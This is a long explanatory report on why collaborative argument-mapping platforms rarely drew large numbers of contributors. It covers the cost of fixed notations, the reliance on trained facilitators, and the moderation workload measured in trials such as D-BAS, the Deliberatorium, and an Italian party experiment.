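# Why Collaborative Argument-Mapping Platforms Rarely Scaled, and What AI-Assisted Deliberation Can Learn

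## What argument-mapping platforms are and how far they spread

An argument map shows a debate as separate short points, with links such as "answers", "supports" and "opposes" between them. An argument-mapping platform is a website or program in which many people build one map together. Researchers have written such software since the 1980s, and companies, charities and volunteers later added their own. These platforms are usually contrasted with online forums, where people post free text and the software arranges the posts by time or by reply.

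The idea of using computers to help people construct and analyse arguments is about as old as interactive computing. Jeuris (2018), in *Socratrees*, traces it to Vannevar Bush and Douglas Engelbart, who imagined much of modern computing before it existed. An earlier survey had found 37 public, web-based systems for this purpose. Jeuris, who had designed a debate site himself, judged that such systems had seen little use outside niche communities.

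### IBIS, and a street as an example

Many of these platforms use the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), a notation that Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed in 1970, or something close to it. In *The MIT Collaboratorium*, Klein (2007) chose IBIS for a platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because it is simple and groups had already used it in hundreds of decisions. The nodes of an IBIS map are issues, ideas and arguments. An issue is a question that needs an answer, an idea is one possible answer, and an argument counts for or against an idea or another argument.

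Suppose a resident posts this comment on a town forum:

> We should close Mill Street to cars because the pavement by the school is too narrow for the children. I know the shops would lose customers who drive. Making the street one-way might be enough, and it would keep the parking.

In IBIS the comment becomes six nodes:

- Issue: How can we make Mill Street safer for children on foot?
  - Idea: Close the street to cars.
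    - For: The pavement by the school is too narrow for the children.
    - Against: The shops would lose customers who drive.
  - Idea: Make the street one-way.
    - For: The parking would stay.

The mapper had to supply the question at the top because the resident never wrote it. A different mapper might have written "What should we do with Mill Street?", which would allow ideas about trees and café tables. The map also omits the resident's concession ("I know") and hesitation ("might be enough") because IBIS has no node for either.

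The baker replies that most of her customers come on foot. On the forum, her post goes at the bottom of the thread or under the resident's whole comment, regardless of which point she is answering. On the map, it goes directly beneath the node about lost customers, as an argument against it. Another shopkeeper who arrives a week later with the same worry about trade finds it already there and doesn't need to write it again. The map also shows that nobody has yet argued against the one-way street.

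Builders promised that, unlike a forum, an argument map would show each point once, keep related points together, and make gaps visible. Klein argues that in a long discussion it is hard to find out whether somebody has already made a point, so people either post small variants of it repeatedly or keep quiet because they assume it has been made. Nor can anyone tell which parts of the subject the group has covered well and which it has skipped. *Reason against the machine?* (2022), a review of 85 publications on the design of mass online deliberation, likewise finds that posts in chronological order are harder to navigate and tend to repeat one another. King (2018), in *Deliberation and Decision Making Online*, reports that one early exercise at MIT reduced a 13-page discussion to a map of eight items. This left readers with much less to read, but the reduction in length doesn't show whether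 the eight items kept what mattered.

Builders also hoped the notation would improve writers' thinking. UTS Connected Intelligence Centre's *Knowledge Cartography* describes choosing a node type as a way to slow people down, because before posting they have to decide whether they are raising a question, proposing an answer or giving a reason. This extra step is a burden for someone who only wants to leave a comment.

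Some platforms use only part of IBIS, dropping the issue and putting reasons for and against under a single claim. Platforms also differ in how they display arguments. Jeuris distinguishes "graphs", which draw every link as a line, from "containers", which group all the points for a claim in one area and all the points against it in another. Containers are easier to take in at a glance but can express fewer kinds of relation.

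### Four measures of scale

An argument-mapping site may collect a hundred thousand entries without influencing anyone, while a map built by five people may reach a minister. This report therefore measures scale in four ways.

1. Contributors: the number of people who have added or edited at least one node. Visitors and idle accounts do not count. Klein put the mapping projects that had run over the internet without a facilitator, a person who guides the discussion or records it as a map, at about ten participants per task.
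2. Readers and reuse: the number of people who consult a map without writing in it, and the uses that others make of its content, for instance in a newspaper, a classroom or a research dataset.
3. Hours of upkeep per contribution: the time that moderators (the people or programs that check, move, merge or reject contributions) spend, divided by the number of contributions. If each one takes six minutes, then 100,000 of them take 10,000 hours, or roughly six people working full-time for a year. A platform can outgrow its staff only if this figure falls or if volunteers absorb it.
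4. Use by decision-makers: whether anyone with power over the question reads the map, commissions it, or promises beforehand to respond to it.

### The platforms

Argument-mapping software began with gIBIS, a research program of the late 1980s, followed by its commercial successor QuestMap and then Compendium. These tools were mostly for meetings and project teams. Attempts to bring argument maps to the general public began around 2006.

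Debategraph was among the earliest of these public sites and had the most prominent clients. David Price, in Britain, and Peter Baldwin, a former government minister in Australia, founded it. In a post for the Open Knowledge Foundation (2010), Price dated the founding to 2006; Jeuris and others give 2008, probably because the site first ran under the name Debatemapper. ParticipateDB's *Debategraph* entry describes the method as breaking a subject into parts, identifying how the parts relate, and presenting both visually. Clicking on a node rearranges the map around it. User ratings set the width of the arrows, with thicker arrows for arguments rated stronger. Maps can link to one another, and a change to a map appears at once on every website that embeds it. *The great debates*, a column in the trade magazine KMWorld, described the aim as a single place to go for any long-running controversy,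 from the Iranian nuclear programme to road congestion in Britain.

Its best-known early project came in June 2007, when Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, gave a lecture on politics and the media. According to the builders' own blog, Debategraph, his office invited them to map the speech and the debate that followed, and the lecture's delegates and a group of invited experts could edit the map live. Klein cited the map as a striking sign of what mapping could do, because most of the press commentaries made only a few points each and the map brought all of them together. But the team did most of that work by reading and analysing 102 media articles, so the project offers little evidence about whether a crowd would have done the same.

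Debategraph's later clients included CNN, the White House's open government team, the Foreign Office and *The Independent*. No other public mapping site of the period had a comparable record of use by decision-makers. It is less clear what the clients got from the maps. King cites a study in which Debategraph helped to analyse policy on obesity. One policy-maker there valued it for collecting and clearly presenting different kinds of data, and cared less about its capacity to support debate. An official who wants a well-organised briefing does not need thousands of contributors, so Debategraph could do well with such clients without attracting many contributors.

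Brooks Lindsay founded Debatepedia, which was modelled on Wikipedia and used the same software. The International Debate Education Association, a non-profit, ran it. Its articles broke a debate into sub-questions and listed the points for and against in two columns. The Institute for the Future of the Book described this layout and the site's fairly strict citation rules. Under the strictest rule, according to a statement by Lindsay that the P2P Foundation reproduces, users could not present their own arguments, only those that scholars, leaders and other public figures had already made. This made sense because a wiki depends on agreement among its editors. Politics divides them, but people who disagree about a war can still agree that a certain senator gave a certain argument for it. The rule suited people who wanted to catalogue arguments, but most people who join a debate want to make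 their own. The baker of Mill Street, for example, could not have added her remark about customers on foot unless a newspaper had printed it first.

By September 2010 the site had 7,185 article pages, according to WikiIndex, a directory of wikis. Fourteen months later it closed to editing. In 2009, Lindsay had brought together the people behind four sites with much the same goal, including his own, for the panel *Creating "the Wikipedia of pros and cons"*, to discuss their successes and failures.

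Argunet required far more work from its users than Arguman did. Argunet was a desktop program, made by philosophers, that also let people share their maps online. Users reconstructed each argument as premises and a conclusion, then marked which arguments supported or attacked which others, a method suited to a seminar on a difficult text. Arguman, which developers in Turkey started in 2014, offered only three connecting words: "because", "but" and "however". One user might propose closing Mill Street "because" the pavement is too narrow, another might object "but" the shops would lose trade, and a third might reply "however" most customers walk. Arguman ran in several languages and let users flag fallacies. It displayed each debate as a single large tree, which became too dense to follow when the debate was busy. The website had gone offline by 2023. The code is free for anyone to run, so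 a lack of software cannot be what keeps Arguman's debates from continuing elsewhere.

Figures for reach are poor, and many come from the platforms' builders. On his project page, Klein says his MIT platform, which he renamed the Deliberatorium, has reached "thousands of individuals." The page still links to the system, but the Civic Tech Field Guide (2021), a directory of such projects, lists it as inactive. Kialo, a site for debates arranged as trees of pro and con claims, has had more outside scrutiny because researchers keep copying its content. *Toward Stance-based Personas for Opinionated Dialogues* (2020) collected 1,580 English discussions with 241,882 distinct claims, and *GraphNLI* (2022) used a January 2020 snapshot with 1,560 discussions. Kialo reported more than 18,000 public debates in 2023. The difference doesn't necessarily mean Kialo exaggerated, since the count of 1,580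 covers only English discussions and the site kept growing. The typical debate is modest in size. *AI in the Gray* (2023) examined about 2,900 popular debates and found a median of 52 arguments and a mean of 131, so a minority of very large debates holds much of the material.

In the table, "builder" marks a figure that comes only from the platform's own makers.

| Platform | Dates | Builder | Best available figure for reach | Open in late 2026? |
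|---|---|---|---|---|
| gIBIS | late 1980s | Conklin and Begeman, at the US research consortium MCC | not known | never a public site |
| QuestMap | 1990s | Conklin's company, Corporate Memory Systems | not known | never a public site |
| Compendium | from the 1990s | researchers at the telephone company NYNEX (later Verizon) and the Open University | not known | unconfirmed |
| Deliberatorium | from 2007 | Klein, MIT | "thousands" of users (builder) | doubtful |
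| Debategraph | from 2006 or 2008 | Price and Baldwin | use in over 100 countries (builder) | active in 2024, since then unconfirmed |
| Debatepedia | 2007–2011 | Lindsay, with the International Debate Education Association | 7,185 article pages in 2010 | closed to editing since November 2011 |
| Argunet | from about 2007 | Betz, Schneider and Voigt | not known | unconfirmed |
| Arguman | from 2014 | volunteer developers in Turkey | not known | no |
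| Kialo | from 2017 | Pitsos, Kialo Inc. | 241,882 claims in 1,580 English discussions, 2020; over 18,000 public debates, 2023 (builder) | yes |
| D-BAS | from the mid-2010s | Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf | not known | unconfirmed |

Pages, countries and claims are different units, and none of them measures how many people wrote in a map. Figures for the hours spent on upkeep are even harder to find.

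Some of these sites have been reused more since their busiest years than during them. Debatepedia's debates now serve as test material for language models, the AI programs that read and produce text. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses 22 of these debates, most with about a dozen nodes. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) builds a larger test from Kialo's topics and opinions. It draws on Kialo for clear structure and on the forum site Reddit for the variety of ways people phrase such opinions. Careful maps are convenient data for this work, though their contributors had a different use in mind.

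### What counts as failure

Most new websites fail, so a list of dead mapping sites proves little without a comparison. *Comparison of Existing Debate Encyclopedias*, compiled by the rival site Wikidebates, covers 13 sites that opened between 2002 and 2017. Five had closed, frozen or stopped updating, and so has Arguman, which the list still counts as active. Seven survivors out of 13 would be a respectable rate for websites in general, but the true rate is surely lower because lists like this leave out forgotten sites. When choosing platforms to study, King found that many tools in existing directories were inactive or showed no sign of large-scale use.

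Debate.org, an ordinary debate site where two people argued in rounds of plain text without a map, is a fairer comparison. *PAKT* (2024), a study of the site's content, reports 81,800 debates and about 53,000 registered users between October 2007 and June 2022, when the site closed because activity had fallen too low. It lasted almost four times as long as Debatepedia stayed open to editing but still closed, so some of the mapping platforms' trouble must come from public debate as a pastime rather than from mapping.

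Debatepedia's founder invited comparison with Wikipedia, which has millions of visits a day to articles in hundreds of languages, according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026). Almost nothing on the web looks successful next to that. Platforms that gather people to work through public problems are a closer comparison. Climate CoLab, a contest site for proposals on climate change with a $10,000 prize for the best overall entry, had over 85,000 participants by King's account. Stanford's online deliberation platform, where organisers assign participants to discussion rooms, had passed 30,000 by December 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). Both totals are generous. Stanford's, for example, includes everyone assigned to a room, whether or not they finished. Even so, Kialo is the only mapping platform that seems likely to be in that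 range.

It is fair to say that mapping platforms rarely scaled, if that means few of them drew more than a few thousand people into writing shared maps. It would be unfair to say that they shut down unusually early or that nobody important ever looked at them. Researchers did not neglect them either. *Reason against the machine?* found that tools for argumentation were the most common design topic, with 18 of the 85 publications, though it still describes online deliberation as being in an experimental phase.

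People have offered four explanations for why these platforms stayed small. The first is that the notation demanded too much, since splitting a thought into nodes and finding the right place for each takes more effort than most people will spend on a comment. The second is that somebody has to merge duplicates and move misplaced points, and that work grows with every new contributor. The third is that people had too little reason to write, since a tidy map mostly benefits strangers who read it later, and often had too little reason to read. The fourth is that hardly any decision-makers had promised to act on a map or even respond to it, so contributors could expect their work to change nothing.

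## The view that writing in a fixed structure costs users too much

The builders of argument-mapping software were among the first to explain why people would not use it. Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman wrote gIBIS to capture design rationale, the reasons behind the choices made in designing software or other products. In *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking*, Conklin, Selvin and colleagues (2003) recall that builders at the time expected designers to record their own issues, options and decisions during meetings once the tools were easy enough.

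Complaints began soon after people started using gIBIS and similar programs. Splitting thoughts into nodes, each with a name and a type, seemed to interrupt the thinking that the map was supposed to record, and finished maps were hard to change. A 1994 survey by Buckingham Shum and Hammond found rather weak evidence that such tools were usable or useful, given the work that had gone into building them. In *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991), Fischer and colleagues concluded from their own systems that "argumentation does not naturally serve design; it must be made to do so."

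Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall gave the fullest version of the argument in *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999). They looked at many kinds of interactive software besides argument maps and found the same failure wherever designers relied on users to sort information into a fixed structure. They attributed it to cognitive overhead, tacit knowledge, premature structure, and structure that depends on the situation.

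### Four costs of the notation

Cognitive overhead is the mental work of using a notation, on top of the work of having something to say. *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005) describes a study of software designers learning QOC, a notation closely related to IBIS that consists of questions, options and criteria. The designers had to do four things at once: separate ideas they had expressed together, decide what type each one was, give it a short but meaningful label, and link it to what was already there.

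If the resident had mapped her three-sentence Mill Street comment herself, she would have had to choose six types, write six labels and draw five links before anyone replied to her. Shipman and Marshall add that some ideas can't be split into separate parts. One example is the resident's concession about the shops, which the map lost, because she was weighing their trade against the children's safety.

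Tacit knowledge is what people can do without being able to explain how. Shipman and Marshall cite an observation by Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, that design students had trouble writing arguments in IBIS, although recordings of their sessions showed that their ordinary conversation already followed its pattern. So the students could already reason this way but lacked practice in describing their reasoning, much as a fluent speaker may be unable to name the parts of a sentence.

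Premature structure results from choosing categories before knowing what one thinks. Suppose the resident first proposes closing the street, then closing it only during the school run, and then letting delivery vans through. She sees this as one proposal getting better, but on a map she must decide whether it is one idea or three. If she enters three, the arguments already attached to the first stay with a proposal she no longer holds. Buckingham Shum (1995) similarly found that laying out separate, competing options did not suit designers while they were developing a single complicated one.

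Finally, the right structure depends on who is using it and for what. Shipman and Marshall report that people disagree about what counts as an issue. On Mill Street, "Where would customers park?" is an issue to a traffic engineer, who can think of several answers. A shopkeeper who types the same words probably means them as an argument against closing the street.

Even experienced mappers have this problem. CATALYST's *Project Test bed* (2015), from an EU-funded project on software for online communities, describes a test on Utopia.de, a German website about sustainable living with more than 80,000 registered members. Three harvesters, people who turn a finished discussion into a usable set of ideas and reasons, collected arguments from scattered forum threads. Together they built three maps, on organic food from discount supermarkets, sustainable fashion and car sharing. They gathered arguments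 first, then ideas, and defined the issues last. They found it hard to agree on a starting point for each map, and they called the grouping and ranking of points "highly subjective".

These difficulties need different remedies. Practice makes splitting and labelling quicker, and in a trial of Klein's platform at Naples the share of correctly structured posts rose over time. Premature structure becomes less of a problem if people write freely first and add types and links later, as Shipman and McCall proposed in 1994. Neither remedy settles a disagreement between two competent mappers about what the question at the top should be, so someone has to choose, and on a public site that choice can look like taking sides.

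In the 1990s, Buckingham Shum and his co-authors argued that reports of overhead should be expected, because builders had hoped that the effort of structuring ideas would improve people's thinking. The CATALYST mappers' experience seems to support that hope, since they said the main advantage of making a map was that they understood the topic better. But the effort comes immediately and the understanding comes later, so a design team that meets every week may benefit, while someone who stops to leave one comment will not.

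### A team that kept using it

Conklin also had evidence from a company that users could bear the burden of writing in a fixed structure. He and K. C. Burgess Yakemovic studied a software team at the computer manufacturer NCR that recorded its work in itIBIS, short for "indented text IBIS". The team needed no special program because it typed issues, ideas and arguments as indented lines in an ordinary text file, much like the Mill Street outline. *Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System* (Yakemovic and Conklin 1990) was the first published account of the trial, and a longer one followed in 1991.

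The team gained a running record of its questions and decisions, and transferring the notes to gIBIS later exposed mistakes in the design. In return, its members had to keep up the notation through months of ordinary project work. Unlike most teams, they also had an advocate of the method among them, Burgess Yakemovic.

Shipman and Marshall report that Conklin and Burgess Yakemovic had little success persuading anyone outside the team to use itIBIS, and had to turn the minutes of meetings back into prose before other groups in the company would engage with them. Conklin and colleagues also recall that people elsewhere in the organisation resisted maps as a way of communicating. This is understandable because a line such as "Against: too slow" reminded team members of a whole conversation from a meeting they had attended, while a colleague from another department had only the line and had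 to learn a notation to read it.

So the notation makes work for readers too, and builders had paid less attention to that. The Utopia.de test gives a rough idea of how much, because visitors there only had to read. More than 800 people opened the maps, but only 27 completed the survey, so the percentages represent very few people, probably the more interested ones. Of those who answered, 54 per cent said the program was not easy to use. Yet 67 per cent said they generally had no problem understanding the contributions in the map, and 44 per cent found it very useful to have the many sides of a topic, normally scattered around the website, summarised in one place. Some complaints were about small type, zooming and the lack of a search box, which better design could fix. Others were about the structure itself, and in response the project added a plain linear view.

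Reading the maps did little to get visitors to write. Asked whether the software helped them make better contributions to online discussions, 36 per cent said "rather not" and another 36 per cent "not at all". CATALYST points out that the site had previously had only ordinary forums and that six weeks is a short time to learn to read a map. That is fair, but few websites can expect visitors to keep trying for even that long.

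LiteMap, the tool in this test, came from a line of research at the Open University. De Liddo and Buckingham Shum describe its aim as providing lightweight IBIS tools for medium to large groups of untrained users. On Utopia.de, however, three harvesters made the map and the untrained users looked at it. In *Understanding Failures and Potentials of Argumentation Tools for Public Deliberation* (2021), De Liddo and Strube, who had both worked on the test, examined why such tools fail and what they might still offer.

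### QuestMap, and the turn to facilitators

The NCR trial encouraged Conklin to go into business. His company's product, QuestMap (first sold as CM/1), let users share IBIS maps over a network. *The paradox of the "practice level" in collaborative design rationale* (Selvin, 2008) gives an unusually frank account of what happened to QuestMap at one customer, the research laboratory of the telephone company NYNEX, where Selvin worked.

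In early 1992 Conklin and his colleagues ran a two-day workshop there. Groups of two or three mapped their positions on questions that divided the laboratory, with the company's staff beside them. Some people who had seemed opposed found that their positions were both possible answers to a larger question. The staff were excited and planned to continue their discussions in the program over the following months.

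Once users were on their own, some of the networked maps stalled after a few contributions, while others grew so fast that people couldn't find where to read or add anything. In some places two people contradicted each other down a long chain of nodes, as they might have on a forum. Within a few months people had stopped using the networked maps. Small groups sharing one screen in person did better, particularly when they checked each node as they went, for example by making sure that a question was a single question and didn't imply its own answer.

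Selvin and his colleague Maarten Sierhuis became good at mapping live meetings and offered it as a service inside the company, eventually in hundreds of sessions. They also trained several dozen people in two-day workshops. Most of the trainees tried the method in a meeting or two, fell behind the conversation and gave up. A few used it for only one project. Clients liked having maps made for them but had little wish to make their own. Demand for the service kept growing until the company had to hire an outside firm and train its consultants to do the mapping.

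People who turned it down had different reasons. Software engineers asked why they should use it when they already had Lotus Notes or Visio, and they disliked having to act as facilitators. People at the Center for Creative Leadership, an outside partner with many skilled facilitators, found the method too technical and too rational. Both groups thought it too hard to choose node types and links in front of an audience while the conversation moved on. These mixed reasons make it difficult to say how much the notation contributed to QuestMap's end, and Conklin and colleagues say only that the product "succumbed to market pressures". One organisation used it for about a decade, so a determined group could work with IBIS. But most users never understood one of QuestMap's more advanced features, which let the same node appear in several maps and is important to the promise of stating each point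 only once.

Compendium, which Selvin's group began to develop in 1998, leaves the structuring to a trained facilitator, so nobody else in the meeting needs to know IBIS. The facilitator listens, types the map on a projected screen and checks the wording with the people in the room. Its builders had come to see fluent mapping as "a whole new literacy", comparable to learning a language, and estimated that reaching an expert level took three to six months. They thought a two-day course was enough for calmer meetings where the mapper could follow a prepared set of questions.

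The builders report that putting a map on the wall slows a meeting down, which can help when people are talking past one another, and that challenging a node on a screen feels less personal than challenging a colleague. According to Buckingham Shum and colleagues, people who are used to the method become unhappy when the facilitator fails to map something they said, because a point on the screen is harder to ignore when it is time to decide. They acknowledge that much of the evidence is anecdotal, and it comes from practitioners with a stake in the method. Even so, it is consistent with Selvin's account, in which clients kept asking for more.

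Compendium also offered a way around the problem the NCR team had met. Facilitators could export a map as a requirements document, a diagram or a web page, so colleagues who had missed the meeting received it in a familiar format.

This solved the problem for meetings but not for the public, because a facilitator can follow only one conversation at a time. A thousand people in groups of ten would need a hundred facilitators, and if each had to reach expert level first, they would need at least 300 months of combined training before the discussion began. Learning IBIS was also less useful than learning to read, because a person who learned it in the 1990s found few maps to read and few colleagues who could read theirs.

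Compendium's builders counted about 3,500 downloads by late 2005, and Selvin counted more than 40,000 by June 2008. Yet he described growth in the core practice, mapping a live discussion with a group, as "somewhere between slow and nonexistent". Plenty of people were curious enough to try the program, so obscurity can't be the main reason so few took up mapping.

### Hiding the structure

Another way to spare users the effort of working with the notation is to hide it inside the software. Computer scientists at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf built D-BAS, the Dialog-Based Argumentation System, to do this. A participant answers a series of short questions, and the program builds the map from the answers. *Dialog-Based Online Argumentation*, by Krauthoff, Meter and Mauve, describes how the system works and how it fared with real users.

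If Mill Street's residents used the program, the baker would first pick a position from a list or write a new one, such as "We should close Mill Street to cars". The program would then prompt her for a reason with an unfinished sentence ending in "because". As she typed, it would list similar statements from other people, so that she could choose one instead of adding a duplicate.

From there the program repeats a loop of three steps. It shows her a single argument from an earlier participant, collects her reaction to it, and uses that reaction to select the next argument. Suppose it shows her the claim that the street should stay open because the shops would lose customers who drive. She has five ways to respond:

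- The reason is false. Hardly any customers drive.
- The reason is true, and she now agrees that the street should stay open.
- The reason is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion. The shops would lose those customers and gain as many on foot.
- The reason is true and does count, but there is a stronger one on the other side, such as the children's safety.
- She doesn't care about this argument.

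Depending on her choice, the program asks her to justify it with an existing statement or one of her own. It then stores the statement, links it to the right place in the map and shows her another argument. She has chosen a type and a link without seeing either term. The third response is the hardest of the five to represent in a notation because it disputes the step from reason to conclusion without disputing either one, but D-BAS lists it alongside the other options.

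The team tried the system on its own department in May 2017. The number of computer science students had more than doubled in three years, and lectures were overcrowded. The dean's office emailed all the students, inviting them to discuss what to do and telling them the department would carefully consider the results. The researchers entered two positions with a few arguments each so that nobody would arrive at an empty page. In less than three weeks, the site had 318 unique visitors, of whom 47 logged in, which they had to do to add anything. Participants contributed 255 statements, including 22 new positions.

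The map they produced was well structured. Most positions attracted more than ten arguments, and chains of argument ran three or four steps deep on average. The researchers checked every reaction that users had chosen and judged that all of them made sense in context, including 137 uses of the difficult third response, compared with 200 in which users denied the reason itself. No blind outside judges took part, but the result is still impressive for people with no training in formal argument, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public cannot produce structured arguments. McCall's students had the same ability, but the difference is that D-BAS didn't ask its users to describe what they were doing.

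Hiding the map created a smaller problem, because users could lose track of where they were in the discussion. In a survey afterwards, in which at most 26 people answered any one question, opinions were favourable overall but weaker on whether the dialogue was clear and predictable. Krauthoff and colleagues planned to respond by showing part of the map next to the dialogue. Two users also gave a position and its justification in one entry, and a third put several reasons into one, so the researchers separated them by hand. The program offered to split any statement that contained the word "and", but six times a user accepted when they shouldn't have, which left two meaningless halves. A language model could now split statements more accurately.

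The participants were an especially favourable group. They were computer science students, who are used to thinking "true, but it doesn't follow". They all faced the same problem every day, and the department had told them it would look at the results. Another group might use the five responses less accurately. Even here, only about one visitor in seven logged in. The others may have disliked the login or the dialogue, or may only have wanted to look around, but IBIS boxes and arrows can't have put them off, since the dialogue didn't require any. The notation therefore explains only part of the low participation in argument mapping.

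D-BAS also relied on its users to check contributions. Anyone could flag a statement as a duplicate, badly worded, off-topic or abusive, and could propose a better version. Other participants voted on the proposal, earning reputation points for helpful actions and losing them for unhelpful ones. They flagged 47 items: 25 edits, 5 duplicates and 17 requests for better wording. Most votes ended three to nil, and every proposal that reached a decision passed. The researchers found that all five duplicates were genuine and that no others remained, although some edits introduced new spelling mistakes. Nobody flagged any statement as abusive or off-topic, so the procedure for deleting contributions, which a public debate would probably need most, went unused.

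## The view that keeping a map in order takes too much labour

The D-BAS trial produced 255 statements, few enough for its researchers to read them all and confirm that no duplicates remained. A public debate can produce thousands, which somebody has to check day after day. On this view, mapping platforms stayed small because hardly anyone was willing to do that work or pay for it.

Most of the evidence comes from the Deliberatorium, Mark Klein's platform at MIT, because Klein and his colleagues counted moderators' hours. The platform is a fair test of this view because Klein designed it to keep those hours low.

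### How the Deliberatorium divides the work

Klein described the procedure in a 2011 entry for a contest run by the Management Innovation eXchange, a website about new ways of managing organisations. Authors first "unbundle" their own contributions into separate issues, ideas and arguments, and place each one in the relevant part of the map. The Mill Street resident, for example, would look for an existing issue about children's safety and add her points there.

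At first only moderators can see a new post. A moderator checks that it makes a single point, has the right type, is in the right place and doesn't repeat another post, and then certifies it, which makes it visible to everyone. If something is wrong, the moderator tells the author how to fix it. Moderators are not supposed to judge whether the point is any good. After certification, other users can comment on, rate and edit the post.

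Open editing would invite sabotage without a further rule that Klein calls "live and let live". Users who disagree with a post must add a counter-argument or a rival idea instead of rewording the post to weaken it. So the baker can't change "The shops would lose customers who drive" to "The shops might lose a few customers", but she can post her point about customers on foot. The rule spares moderators the edit wars of a wiki, in which opponents keep undoing each other's changes, but every disagreement adds a node for somebody to check. The program keeps old versions of each post so that users can undo damage, and it notifies people when a post they follow changes.

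Klein also wanted software to show people where their effort was most needed, because neglected questions are much harder to spot in a map with a thousand nodes than in a meeting of ten people. *Enabling Large-Scale Deliberation Using Attention-Mediation Metrics* (Klein, 2012) proposed measures that would guide users to the issues where they could contribute most, alert moderators to trouble, and show organisers which results were ready to harvest. Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015), a case study in a public directory of democratic experiments, mentions some of the quantities he was using, such as the number of ideas and rebuttals and the depth of the branches.

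The CATALYST project, which ran the Utopia.de test, built many metrics and alerts of this kind. *Project Testbed* (Parent, De Liddo and colleagues, 2015) reports that early users found the abstract signals hard to interpret, so the project added more direct ones and redesigned the displays. A low depth score might mean that people have neglected a branch or that there is little to say about it, and someone still has to read the branch to find out.

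### Trials at Naples and Intel

In *Enabling On-Line Deliberation and Collective Decision-Making through Large-Scale Argumentation*, Iandoli, Klein and Zollo (2009) asked whether argument mapping, which had worked for small groups in one room, could work for a few hundred people online. They ran their first field test in December 2007, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Way to Collaborate*. At the University of Naples, 220 master's students in information engineering spent three weeks debating what use Italy should make of biofuels.

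Klein reports that the students wrote nearly 2,000 posts. About two thirds had the right structure when first submitted, and the share rose to about 85 per cent by the end. Most of the others needed only a simple correction, such as relabelling an "idea" as an argument in favour. Subject experts judged the finished map remarkably comprehensive and well organised, and two part-time moderators were enough to support it.

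*Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation* (Iandoli and Zollo, with Klein, 2010) gives a less favourable account of what seems to be the same trial. It reports 160 members and around 5,000 posts, and concludes that "substantial moderation was needed" to keep the map organised and make users confident with the notation. *Argument Mapping and Content Fusion to Support the Analysis and Synthesis* (Gürkan and Iandoli, 2014) analyses more than 3,000 posts by about 160 participants. These totals may cover different things, but the difference affects estimates of the moderators' workload. Over 21 days, each of two moderators would have had about 48 posts a day to check if there were 2,000 in total, or 119 if there were 5,000. If each post took two minutes, that would be about an hour and a half or four hours of work a day, weekends included.

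Iandoli and Zollo also found that participants communicated a good deal outside the map, possibly because the notation inhibited ordinary conversation. Anything useful they said there would reach the map only if somebody copied it in.

Klein ran his first trial in a company at Intel, on how far the firm should practise "open computing", meaning giving users more access to computing tools and data. Participation was voluntary, and 73 people contributed to the map, many of them from outside the company. One moderator supported it "with very little effort". Klein put the cost to Intel at close to zero, though he gave no count of hours.

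He contrasted this with an ordinary web forum that Intel had run on a different subject, organisational health. About 300 people wrote 1,000 posts, and a team spent over 160 hours summarising them, or roughly ten minutes a post. The team found a lot of repetition and little real debate, and many of the ideas in its report came from the team itself. Google had a similar problem when it asked the public which charitable projects it should fund. It received 150,000 ideas, recruited 3,000 employees to sort them, and fell nine months behind schedule.

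Klein chose these examples to make forums look bad, and the two Intel discussions differed in topic, size and participants. But they show that an organisation can need a lot of labour at the end of a forum discussion to make use of what people wrote. A member of the IT staff at Intel, the customer, likewise said that the "moderate-as-you-go" approach had saved time in processing the results. To measure how much time it saves, someone had to run a map and a forum side by side.

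### The Italian experiment

Klein and his colleagues did this in the spring of 2012 with Insieme per il PD ("Together for the PD"), an online community that was also a registered faction of Italy's Democratic Party. *From Shouting Matches to Argument Maps* (Klein, Spada and Paulson, 2023) gives the most detailed account. The party's leaders chose electoral reform as the topic because it was prominent and did not divide people neatly along ideological lines. Italy had used a much-criticised voting system since 2005, and a recent attempt to hold a referendum on it had failed.

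A month of advertising brought in 640 volunteers. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 160, balancing the groups for characteristics such as age, education and influence within the party. Two groups used the Deliberatorium. The other two used a forum made by removing the map from the same program, so everyone had the same menus, help pages and background material. All four groups discussed which electoral law Italy should adopt, what else they should ask about the electoral system, and what topics they should deliberate about in future. They had three weeks for discussion and a final week for voting.

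Ten graduate students, many with argument-mapping experience, served as moderators. They only removed spam and abuse in the forum, but in the map they certified posts, moved or relabelled misfiled ones, and wrote to authors whose posts needed more work. Authors were notified of every change and could reject it.

Of the 640 volunteers, 373 logged in at least once and 194 wrote at least one post. Klein, Spada and Paulson count 304 people as completing the discussion, 152 in each format. *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation*, a preliminary report from 2012 by Klein, Spada and Calabretta, put the number involved at over 400.

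The map took 42 hours to moderate and the forum took 3. After the discussion ended, however, moderators spent another 160 hours rebuilding the forum as an argument map so that the team could compare the content of the two formats.

| | Map | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation during the discussion | 42 hours | 3 hours |
| Turning the result into a map afterwards | none | 160 hours |
| Total moderator time | 42 hours | 163 hours |
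| Ideas | 78 | 290 |
| Moderator time per idea | 32 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Arguments per idea, with the forum as 1 | more than 2 | 1 |
| Moderator time per argument, with the forum as 1 | less than 0.5 | 1 |

The forum took almost four times as much labour in total (163 hours against 42), but it also produced almost four times as many ideas (290 against 78). Each structured idea therefore took about half an hour of a moderator's time in either format, with 0.56 hours in the forum and 0.54 in the other.

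Each argument took less labour in the map than in the forum. If the forum averaged *a* arguments per idea, it had 290*a* arguments, which took an average of 163 ÷ 290*a*, or 0.56/*a*, hours each. The map averaged more than 2*a* arguments per idea, so it had more than 156*a* arguments, which took an average of less than 42 ÷ 156*a*, or 0.27/*a*, hours each. The forum may still have had more arguments in total, since the map would have needed 3.7 times as many per idea to match it.

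These calculations depend heavily on the 160 hours, which the team spent for its study. A party that only wanted to know what its members thought could have asked for a short summary. If processing the forum had taken less than 39 hours, about eight minutes per idea, the forum would have required less labour overall and far less per idea. Intel's experience suggests that even a summary of a thousand posts can take longer than that. But an organiser who never intended to process the discussion would have spent only three hours.

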